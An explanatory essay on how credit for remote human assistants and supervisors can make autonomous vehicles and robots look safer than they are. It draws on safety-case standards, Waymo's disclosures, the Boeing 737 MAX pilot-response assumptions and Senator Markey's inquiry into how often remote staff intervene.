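# Does credit for human fallback inflate the claimed safety of autonomous robots and vehicles?

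## What does it mean to credit a human in a safety claim?

Autonomous robots and vehicles find their own way through streets, pavements or buildings with nobody at the controls. The best-known kind are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers; others haul freight or deliver parcels. Their operators keep staff on call, often in a distant office, who view the machine's camera images and help when the automation cannot resolve a situation. The office of US Senator Edward Markey investigated this practice and reported that every operator of autonomous vehicles relies on such workers and that the public generally does not know it.

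Waymo, a US robotaxi company, faced questions about its use of remote human assistance at a Senate hearing in February 2026. Miller (2026) recounts in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that three people contacted him afterwards, believing the company had admitted something shameful. Whether the admission was shameful depends on what a company claims about its machine and how much of that claim relies on remote staff.

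### Safety cases and credit

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several industries adopted safety cases before self-driving cars existed, often after a disaster. The main reference for autonomous products is the standard UL 4600. UL, the organisation behind it, describes its approach as claim-based, meaning that the standard prescribes topics and the maker has to argue each one.

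*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo argues that its service is safe. Waymo's main claim is that the service carries no unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. To support this claim, engineers sort hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's construction, the way it drives or the daily running of the service. They set acceptance criteria and gather evidence that the service meets them. The risk that remains after all the protective measures is the residual risk. To take *credit* for a measure is to count its effect when working out the residual risk.

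*Human-fallback credit* is the reduction in claimed risk that rests on a person stepping in when the automation fails or asks for help. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road where building work hides the pedestrian signal. The robot stops at the kerb, sends pictures to an office and requests an instruction, and a worker replies "go" or "wait". Stopping at the kerb is a protective measure that belongs to the machine, and the worker's reply is a separate one. If the maker claims a lower risk of collision with a car because the worker will usually be right, that reduction is human-fallback credit.

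A maker who claims this credit has to prove that the robot will detect when it cannot read the signal, that the call will go through, and that someone will answer while a reply is still useful, see enough in the pictures and judge them correctly. That person's skill cannot help if the robot never calls. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, pointed to detection as the danger. He said a vehicle that fails to call when it should may be "driving confused without realizing it".

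The maker can also claim no credit for the worker. It then has to show that the robot is safe with nobody in the office. The robot waits at the kerb until its own sensors confirm a gap or somebody fetches it, and the worker only saves time. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, took this position in a letter to Markey. The company wrote that a truck's safety should not suffer if nobody responds to its request, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

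A safety case that takes no credit for human help needs more than a statement that the automation stays in charge. If a robot enters the road because a worker replied "go", when its own sensors would have kept it at the kerb, the safety argument depends on the worker being right. Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that any reply that changes the machine's behaviour bears on safety, and that a reply was not worth requesting if it changes nothing. Waymo answers that its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that they can reject a suggestion. A claim of zero credit therefore needs proof that the machine will catch a wrong reply. Every company told Senator Markey that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that.

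UL 4600 gives limited help in deciding how much credit to give a human. Its scope, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, excludes how much human operators reduce or add to risk by driving or supervising a machine. That exclusion does not clearly cover a worker who only gives advice on request, which is one reason the person's exact job matters.

### Supervisors, remote drivers and remote assistants

A supervisor watches the machine continuously and must step in without being prompted. In a car, this person usually sits behind the wheel with a full view of the road and working pedals. A remote supervisor watches over a data link and may have copies of those controls or only a stop button. Supervision works only if the person notices trouble in time, and Koopman warns in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that long uneventful periods slow people's reactions when the computer makes a mistake.

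A *remote driver* is a person who steers, accelerates or brakes a vehicle from outside it. The driver relies on camera images that arrive with a delay, and has less sense of the surroundings than someone in the driver's seat. The automation may handle part of the job, such as holding a set speed, but the person does the rest continuously, so a poor connection is a direct hazard.

A *remote assistant* is a person outside the vehicle who gives it information or advice while the automation keeps control. The vehicle starts the exchange. At Waymo, the assistant sees live feeds from the car's exterior cameras (Waymo, 2024), and Zoox, another robotaxi company, also shows its staff the car's intended action. The assistant might state whether a traffic light is red or green, confirm that a stopped vehicle is a school bus, or suggest a path around an obstruction, but cannot brake the car. Waymo wrote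 in its letter to Markey that advice usually arrives within seconds, that the car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and that the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, and nobody follows a particular car between requests.

Organizations define remote roles differently. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts watching the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions as remote driving, which makes a remote supervisor a kind of remote driver. Its entry on remote assistance excludes such interventions. Some companies also let the same staff do more than one job. Tesla told Markey that its remote workers advise the car but may, as a last resort, drive it directly, taking over only at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph.

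Koopman objects that the split between driver and assistant hides some of the driving that assistants do. Under SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary, recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task, so a worker who decides what colour a light is has done part of the driving without touching a wheel. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman goes further and argues that supplying one additional input is enough to make a person a driver. The definitions above cover only who controls the motion and leave open who is responsible for the result.

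### When nobody answers

The connection to a human can drop, or the human can be busy, so the machine needs a safe state it can reach on its own. This *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that the system should reach when it cannot continue safely. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), following SAE J3016, gives its purpose as reducing the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The delivery robot stops at the kerb. A robotaxi could stop in a parking space, on the shoulder or, in worse cases, in the lane it is already in.

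Stopping and calling for help often go together. Guidance on remote assistance from AVSC (2023), a consortium of developers, links both to situations beyond what the designers provided for. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that a car stays stopped if remote staff cannot resolve the problem, and that the company may then send people to the scene.

A "minimal risk" stop still carries some risk. A stationary car in a fast lane is an obstacle, and Waymo has built a tool for one version of this problem. It lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Getting to the stopping place can also do harm. After a collision in San Francisco, a robotaxi from the company Cruise began to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. It had sent an alert to the remote centre but did not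 wait for a reply. A safety case that claims no human credit therefore has to show that the stop and the way there are safe, and that the vehicle can stay there until somebody comes.

### Explicit and uncounted credit

*Explicit credit* is stated in the safety case, with a probability or an argument that the person will succeed. Anyone who can read the case can challenge it, for example by arguing that the tests were too easy or the staff too few. *Uncounted credit* is human help that improves the results but is not reported, so readers attribute the results to the machine and have no number to challenge.

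A company can have uncounted credit without having claimed any credit. Suppose the delivery robot's maker has shown that the residual risk is acceptable with the office empty, and the robot then works for a year with the office fully staffed. Occasionally a worker spots a cyclist whom the sensors would have missed and replies "wait", or moves the robot on from a narrow kerb where a lorry might have clipped it. The maker then publishes the year's collisions per thousand miles, and the figure is lower than the robot would have managed alone. The safety case, which covered what happens when nobody answers, contained nothing false, but the published figure comes from a year in which a worker nearly always answered.

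Waymo's published safety figures have this structure. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It attributes the result to "the Waymo Driver", its name for the automation. The rates are crashes per mile, and the total mileage includes miles on which a remote assistant helped. Lower down, Waymo answers a question about whether the cars are really autonomous by calling remote assistance "part of the reason" it has been able to scale up safely.

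That remark is an acknowledgement and should not be treated as a measurement. It could mean that assistants prevented crashes, or equally that they freed stuck cars, which made a large fleet practical but had little effect on the crash rate. Koopman told AutoVision News that remote assistance, as the industry group defines it, improves availability rather than safety, and that frequent calls are a worry for the business model. But in his own essays he disputes that real assistants stay within that definition. Nobody can tell from a crash rate alone how much the assistants lowered it.

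Waymo's published method also does not show whether the company claims explicit credit for remote assistance. Favarò and colleagues include remote assistance in the safety case, which covers the whole ride service, but describe the automation as performing the entire driving task without relying on human intervention. These statements can both be true, but the paper sets out a method rather than the case itself, so a reader cannot tell whether the case credits remote staff with a probability, credits them through an argument, or gives them no credit.

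### The objection and the reply

Critics of human-fallback credit usually press three claims together, and they need separating because each can be true while the others are false.

One objection to crediting human fallback is that the safety figure understates the risk of the machine alone, or even of the machine with its helpers. Testing this means estimating what would have happened with less help or worse help. Another objection, about disclosure, is that the credit hides the machine's weaknesses, since the crash record doesn't show situations that the automation couldn't handle but a worker resolved. Either problem can occur without the other. A company could publish an accurate crash rate while keeping every request for help secret, or publish every request and still overstate how reliably its staff respond.

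The remaining claim is that the operator becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure over which they had limited control. Whether this happens depends more on law, contracts and company practice than on statistics. A manufacturer might accept full liability for a machine whose record overstates its safety. It might also let a remote worker take the blame for a crash even if that worker had contributed nothing to the machine's safety record.

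The main reply is that passengers and other road users are exposed to the whole service, including the people who help run it, so a safety claim may count those people just as it counts the brakes. The credit is legitimate if it is limited enough that the machine stays acceptably safe when nobody responds, and if the maker proves that the people will act as the claim assumes.

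## How can that credit make a machine look safer than it is?

Credit for human fallback can mislead in two ways. A maker can overestimate how much harm its staff prevent and so claim too low a risk, even though the machine itself is no worse. It can also build a less reliable machine because it expects staff to help. Both mistakes start from an estimate of how often a person will step in successfully, which is hard to get right.

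### Which harm can a person prevent?

The previous section described delivery robots that stop at the kerb so that staff in an office can decide whether they should cross. Harm from a fleet of these robots has three sources.

Sometimes a robot fails dangerously without calling for help. For example, it may misread a pedestrian signal, detect no error and drive in front of a car. Staff cannot prevent these failures, or those where the robot calls too late for anyone to act. Let U be the total number of both kinds in a million hours of operation.

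At other times a robot fails dangerously but calls for help in time. For example, it gets stuck halfway across the road, detects the problem and asks the staff for help while the nearest car is still far away. If there are D such failures and the staff prevent harm in a share c of them, D(1 − c) harmful events remain.

The rest of the harm comes from requests by robots that were in no danger. A robot waiting at the kerb would be safe if nobody replied, but a worker who wrongly replies "go" sends it into traffic. Let R be the number of such requests, and w the probability that the reply is wrong, the robot obeys it, and harm follows. These requests then add R·w harmful events on average. Remote assistants have given real vehicles wrong answers, as a later section describes.

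The harm rate, H, is the sum:

H = U + D(1 − c) + R·w

This is a simplification because it counts every failure that nobody averts as one harmful event, whether the result is a scratched bumper or a death. But it is enough to show where a safety claim can go wrong.

Suppose that in a million hours, the robots have 2 dangerous failures without a useful call to staff and 8 with one. The staff avert 90% of those 8, which leaves 0.8. The robots also send 100,000 harmless requests, and a wrong reply to 1 in 100,000 of them causes harm, which adds 1. The total is 2 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.8 harmful events per million hours.

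Now suppose the maker has tested its staff, recorded a 99% rescue rate and applied it to all ten dangerous failures. The maker would claim a harm rate of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, when the real rate is 38 times higher.

| What the calculation assumes (invented figures) | Harmful events per million hours |
|---|---|
| Nobody in the office | 10 |
| The staff as they really perform | 3.8 |
| Staff who avert every failure they hear about in time, with the same wrong replies to harmless requests | 3 |
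| A 99% rescue rate for all ten failures | 0.1 |

Most of the gap between 0.1 and 3.8 comes from the two failures that the staff never heard about in time. If the maker applies the 99% only to the other eight, its claim rises to 2.08. Including the wrong replies to harmless requests brings it to 3.08. Correcting the rescue rate from 99% to 90% adds the last 0.72. A critic who attacked only the 99% would therefore leave most of the error in place. (A 99% rescue rate divides the risk by a hundred, and a later section examines a proposal to allow no more than a factor of ten.)

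The staff in this example are still worth having. They cut the harm from 10 events to 3.8, and the maker could honestly claim that reduction. But no amount of staff training would get the rate below 3, because better rescues don't prevent failures in which the robot never calls for help, or wrong replies to harmless requests. To go lower, the maker has to make the robot better at detecting its own confusion or reduce the harm from wrong replies.

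Harmless requests deserve more attention than they usually get because they are so common. The staff prevent 7.2 harmful events per million hours. If 1 harmless request in 10,000 led to harm instead of 1 in 100,000, wrong replies would cause 10 harmful events per million hours, bringing the total to 12.8. The fleet would then be safer without the staff. Waymo has its cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, which raises R, but the cars can reject suggestions, which should lower w. Whether this practice is safe depends on how much R and w change.

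A maker also has trouble measuring c, because the rescues that matter are rare. By a standard statistical calculation, to be 95% confident that the staff avert at least 99% of the failures they hear about, the maker would need to see them avert roughly 300 in a row. At 8 such failures per million hours, that would take more than 37 million hours of operation. The maker will usually have to estimate c from staged tests instead, where the staff may expect trouble and may see one clear problem at a time.

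Even an accurate average rescue rate can make robots look safer than they are, because staff may rescue a smaller share of robots just when more of them fail. If a snowstorm covers the cameras of many robots at once, for example, the office gets a rush of requests with poor pictures, and each robot waits longer for a reply. A maker who multiplies the robots' average failure rate by the staff's average miss rate assumes that the two are unrelated, and so underestimates the risk when both rise together.

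### Do people get worse as the machine gets better?

So far c has been fixed, but it may depend on how often the machine fails, especially when a human supervisor has to notice trouble without a prompt.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a test car and its human supervisor as one system. The system's failure rate includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to handle those failures, which is the same calculation as D(1 − c). They argue that the two rates are linked, since it becomes harder for a supervisor to keep the car safe as the automation matures.

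A supervised car is dangerous when it fails too rarely to keep its supervisor attentive but too often to be safe without one. A car that swerves towards the kerb every few minutes keeps its supervisor alert, at least until fatigue sets in. If the car makes only one serious mistake in several weeks, the supervisor has almost nothing to do and plenty of reason to trust it, so when the mistake comes they may be looking elsewhere or may need several seconds to understand what is happening. Such lapses matter much less if the car hardly ever fails.

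Suppose, as an invented example, that a car has 10 dangerous failures per million hours and its supervisors catch 99% of them, which leaves 0.1 harmful events. Engineers then cut the failures to 1, but the supervisors now have so little to do that they catch only 80%, which leaves 0.2. Harm has doubled even though the automation fails a tenth as often. The supervisors would have had to catch at least 90% to keep harm from rising. If the engineers later cut the failures to 0.1, harm could not exceed its original level even if the supervisors caught nothing.

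The maker's claim is wrong by more than that. If it measured the 99% rescue rate before the improvement and still uses it afterward, it will claim 0.01 harmful events per million hours, when the real figure is 20 times that. This can happen without anyone falsifying data, because the rescue rate was accurate when the maker measured it.

Koopman and Osyk conclude that a safety case for road testing is credible only if the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time, manages the failure adequately, and faces a pattern of failures that a person can supervise effectively. The last condition is unusual because it makes the frequency and type of the car's failures part of the argument about the human. It also means that a company may need to tighten its rules for supervisors as a test car improves, even though it may want to relax them.

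The underlying idea predates self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about operators in process industries, such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when something goes wrong, and automation makes both of these jobs harder.

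Bainbridge, citing studies that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead. But somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators will not check it effectively after it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

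Taking over is hard because skills fade. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. A person who has to act at once can't do this and must rely on minimal information. Operators also usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than ordinary operation.

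Practice can help. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators intervene so rarely.

Her advice on emergencies is close to the reasoning behind the minimal risk condition. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. People can take over when they have several minutes to work out what is happening, or when they have practised a fast response until it is nearly automatic.

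This is good support for the direction of Koopman and Osyk's argument, but it does not supply the numbers. The half-hour limit concerns attention to a source of information that rarely changes, and it cannot be converted into the share of failures that a car's supervisor would miss. The fall from 99% to 80% in the example could be too large or too small for a real fleet. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which reviewed Bainbridge's argument through case studies in three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Better equipment alone is therefore unlikely to remove the problem.

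MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, goes further on cars. It states that human drivers cannot provide reliable backup for automated vehicles, and criticises the common assumption that they can detect and respond to hazards that the automation misses. "Cannot" is too strong if it means that drivers never help. Supervisors can catch a useful share of failures, yet far fewer than a safety case assumes. A maker that wants to credit them needs to measure what share of failures its own supervisors catch in the current version of its car, in tests that include long uneventful periods, and to repeat the measurement when the car improves.

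The half-hour limit has little bearing on remote assistants, who wait for the car to request help. For them, dangerous requests are hard to spot among routine ones. In the delivery example, the staff receive 12,500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Steady work may keep them awake, but it gives them little practice with emergencies and good reason to expect the next request to be routine. They also open each request without having watched the robot beforehand, the lack of preparation that Bainbridge described.

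### How can credit lower the standard of the machine?

So far, the maker's claims about its staff have not changed the machine itself. Credit does more damage if engineers rely on it when deciding how reliable a part needs to be.

Car engineers were giving ordinary drivers this kind of credit long before robotaxis carried passengers. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, they rate each hazard a malfunction could cause on three scales. Severity is how badly it could hurt someone, and exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* is how likely the people involved are to avert harm after the malfunction. Together, the ratings set the *integrity requirement*, which is how rigorously engineers must design and check the component, from level A to level D, the strictest. For a hazard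 with the highest severity and exposure ratings, the requirement is level D if drivers would find it difficult to control and level B if almost any driver could manage.

This is a sensible rule for a car with a driver. If the power assistance for the brakes fails, a driver can press harder on the pedal, so the failure is less serious than a total loss of braking. Demanding the strictest engineering for every part would make cars more expensive for little benefit.

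Credit for a driver's help can make a car look safer than it is once the driver is removed. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a cheap component fails 10 times per million hours and an expensive one fails once. If drivers avert 90% of the harm, the cheap component causes 1 harmful event per million hours, the same as the expensive one without a driver's help, so the cheap component is a reasonable choice. But if a company then converts the car to drive itself and the automation cannot do what the driver did, the rate rises to 10. The component still meets the requirement that the car's original designers set, and their paperwork is still correct for the car they designed.

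Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that a company adding automation to a conventional vehicle may cite the vehicle's conformity to ISO 26262 without noticing that the conformity assumed a competent driver. The automation must then provide every ability that the original designers credited to that driver. If the company cannot see the original analysis, it may have to guess what those abilities are.

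Some of the ways drivers compensate for vehicle failures are easy to overlook. Koopman, Kane and Black list responses that they have noted or experienced themselves, including keeping control after a tyre blowout and pumping the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system fails on a slippery road. A driver can also steer around hazards after debris shatters the windscreen, counteract an engine that accelerates without a command, or stop the car by starlight after the headlights fail. People usually think of a self-driving system as recognising objects and planning a path, not as handling these failures. Yet the brakes, lights or engine control may meet a lower standard because a driver was expected to compensate if they failed.

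The remedy is to obtain or reconstruct the designers' analysis, find out what they assumed a human driver would do, and then show that the automation can do the same or that the vehicle is safe for some other reason. Where the assumptions are unavailable, the three engineers recommend that the company systematically examine how each of the vehicle's components could fail and whether the automation would respond safely. The company should also assume that any defect reported in similar production cars could occur in its own. Their examples include a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel, and brakes that respond with a significant delay.

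They concede that the component analysis will be difficult to apply to the worst malfunctions, since the company still has to decide whether the original vehicle deals with those by itself. They show a gap in the reasoning of a safety case, but not how often it has hurt anyone, because they do not count the resulting crashes. The gap is most worrying where one company builds the vehicle and another adds the automation, because a company that designs both can change the controllability ratings before it chooses the parts.

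Remote staff are a poor replacement for the missing driver because remote assistants cannot brake the car and remote drivers see the road with a delay. For a malfunction that leaves a second or two to react, a careful safety case would give remote staff no controllability credit and require the vehicle to handle the malfunction on its own.

### What did Boeing assume about pilots?

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when designers assume too much of a trained pilot at the controls. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX was not autonomous, but its approval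 rested on an explicit claim about how pilots would respond when the automation went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains how that claim entered the design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB, which investigates accidents in the United States, took part in both foreign investigations. Its account of the flights relies on the preliminary accident reports, and it examined how Boeing had certified MCAS rather than every cause of the crashes.

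The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737 generation. In some conditions, their size and housing tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two sensors could activate it, so a fault in one sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. If they did and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the nose down again five seconds later.

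Boeing had to assess the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and could counteract it by using the controls normally, without a special procedure. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow their memorised procedures.

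If the movement continued, Boeing expected the crew to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure for it. The pilots would hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot, turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

On this basis Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four classes (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic). "Major" meant that the event was unlikely and could reduce the pilots' control or the redundancy of the aircraft's systems, or increase the crew's workload. The class set the safety requirements for the equipment, crew procedures and training, so Boeing had to show the FAA only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. A favourable assumption about pilots had therefore helped to set the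 standard for the machine, much as controllability does for a car.

The class could not be more reliable than the assumption about pilots used to assign it. The NTSB did not claim that a more serious class would have prevented the crashes. That would depend on what Boeing changed in response.

Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering flight simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the extra force on the column, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low-speed flight. It repeated the assessment with pilots in a simulator and kept the same hazard class.

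The tests did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor because, Boeing told the NTSB, it wanted to evaluate the response to an unwanted MCAS movement regardless of its cause. But a faulty sensor also sets off other warnings, so the test pilots dealt with the movement without the alarms that would accompany it in flight. A similar mistake with delivery robots would be to test the office staff with a single clear question on the screen, when the fault behind the question also freezes the video and triggers several other alerts.

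### What did the crews face?

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may stall, started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit also disagreed. The crew countered several nose-down movements with the electric trim before they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain used the cutout switches to turn the system off, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and switched it off again. The crew then flew with manual trim until they landed.

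That rescue succeeded, but it did not remove the fault. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and another warning light. The aircraft then took off as flight 610 with the same 20-degree error.

The crew of flight 610 had the stick shaker and the conflicting readings from the start, and asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the nose down for 10 seconds. They countered it, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times. The crew responded each time with the electric trim, but did not fully counter the last few movements.

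On November 7, 2018, after that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian aircraft took off four months after the order.

On flight 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, about 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker activated, and the crew also had conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a general caution alert. MCAS moved the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly countered it. After a second movement, the pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs,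 which suggests the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again, and the aircraft began its final descent.

The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on the three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions, even on the flight that landed safely. That crew eventually did the right thing, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the failure promptly. In the harm-rate formula, c depends on when the person acts as well as on what the person does, because a correct response can come too late.

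Three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots would have coped, and the NTSB did not try. The stronger evidence is that Boeing had assessed the response to one symptom, whereas the crews had to pick out that symptom among several others. The NTSB cited research in which competing alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their responses. It also compared the crashes with that of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where investigators found that successive failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

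Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for flight-control systems on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular system design, and that the available qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The safety assessment therefore depended on a probability that the industry had acknowledged it could not estimate.

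### What did regulators change?

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany it. Where pilots might respond differently, the NTSB wanted Boeing to change the design, procedures or training. It also asked for the same review of other large passenger aircraft, and for the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

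The remaining recommendations were for the FAA to develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots, then write those tools into its rules and guidance. They also included setting design standards for systems that show pilots which failure to deal with first, and requiring aircraft to have such systems. Flight Safety Foundation quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt on the "gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and the real-world experiences" of the crews.

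Congress responded at the end of 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119(b) bars the FAA from approving a new or amended aircraft design unless the applicant has shown that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*). The ban takes effect the day after the FAA issues the regulations that the Act requires. Nearly two years after the second crash, Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on human factors in the cockpit, also reported that the agency was starting a review of the research on pilots' response times to alerts.

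The Act also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers make about pilots, including how they respond to failures that set off several conflicting alerts. It required the reviewers to compare those assumptions with operational data and to consider that pilots' competence and training vary around the world. An assumption that is correct for a manufacturer's test pilots may be wrong for pilots at some of the airlines that buy the aircraft.

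*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), found that there was still no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment. It recommended that the industry create a method for documenting and tracking these assumptions and testing them with pilots who represent the eventual users. The tests should cover a system alone and in combination with others, including parts of the aircraft that the manufacturer has not changed. The finding is more persuasive because GAMA represents manufacturers and judged that existing guidance already dealt adequately with many of the recommendations made after the crashes.

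The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments*, which took effect on September 26, 2024, made the requirements for assessing aircraft systems more consistent. Much of it concerns latent failures, which go undetected when they occur. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, all made before the MAX crashes. One of them, from 2014, asked for guidance to ensure that manufacturers fully identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. The FAA included that request in the advice that accompanies the rule.

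Manufacturers have meanwhile worked on the method. In December 2024, GAMA's Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group published a procedure for predicting crew errors, judging their severity and validating the results. In December 2025, seven years after the first crash, the group followed with a guide to choosing representative pilots for certification tests.

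## Do published safety records hide how much people help?

Boeing had recorded its assumption about pilots, so investigators could compare it with what three crews did. Outsiders can't make that comparison for robotaxis. The companies report their crashes, and Waymo also volunteers its mileage, but none publishes how often a remote worker helped a car or what the car would have done without help.

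### What did the companies tell Senator Markey?

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often the vehicles called on these workers, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions the worker's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. His office made further inquiries but reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that every company had refused to disclose how often its staff intervene.

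The companies refused in different ways. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that a published number could mislead because its rate changes constantly as the technology improves and companies have no standard way of counting. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers and referred to trade secrets at the end of its letter. Zoox described how its staff give guidance but not how often. Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day, but called the raw number "not material" to understanding the automation's performance and withheld it as a trade secret.

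Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This is useful evidence that one weakness has shrunk relative to the others. But Motional did not give the total number of interactions for either period, so requests could have fallen by almost nine-tenths or risen tenfold.

The companies were more open about signal delay. Five of the seven gave figures for how long a signal takes to travel between vehicle and office, with averages of about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. These figures help in judging whether a person could drive remotely, but not how often people help.

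Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told WIRED that companies have a reason to hide how much their remote staff do. Disclosing it, she said in remarks quoted by Futurism, would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are". In her view, the public would then see that true autonomy is still a long way off.

This argument has some merit. Waymo volunteers its mileage, which makes its record look good, and a company with very few requests for human help would seem to have the same motive to publish them. But the first company to publish would have no rival's figure for comparison, so even a respectable figure might hurt its reputation. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, recalls that people treated Cruise's frequent need for human help as something of a scandal, although other companies also relied on help and had good reason to. A company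 with a high rate would stay quiet, and so would one with a middling rate that feared bad publicity. The silence is therefore a reason to ask companies again for their rates, but we can't infer the rates from it.

Koopman also warns that counting requests for help can make the cars less safe if managers are under pressure to reduce them, because a car that fails to request help may do something dangerous on its own. A published league table would add to that pressure. The count would need to be accompanied by a figure for how often cars should have requested help and did not.

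### What do Waymo's figures measure?

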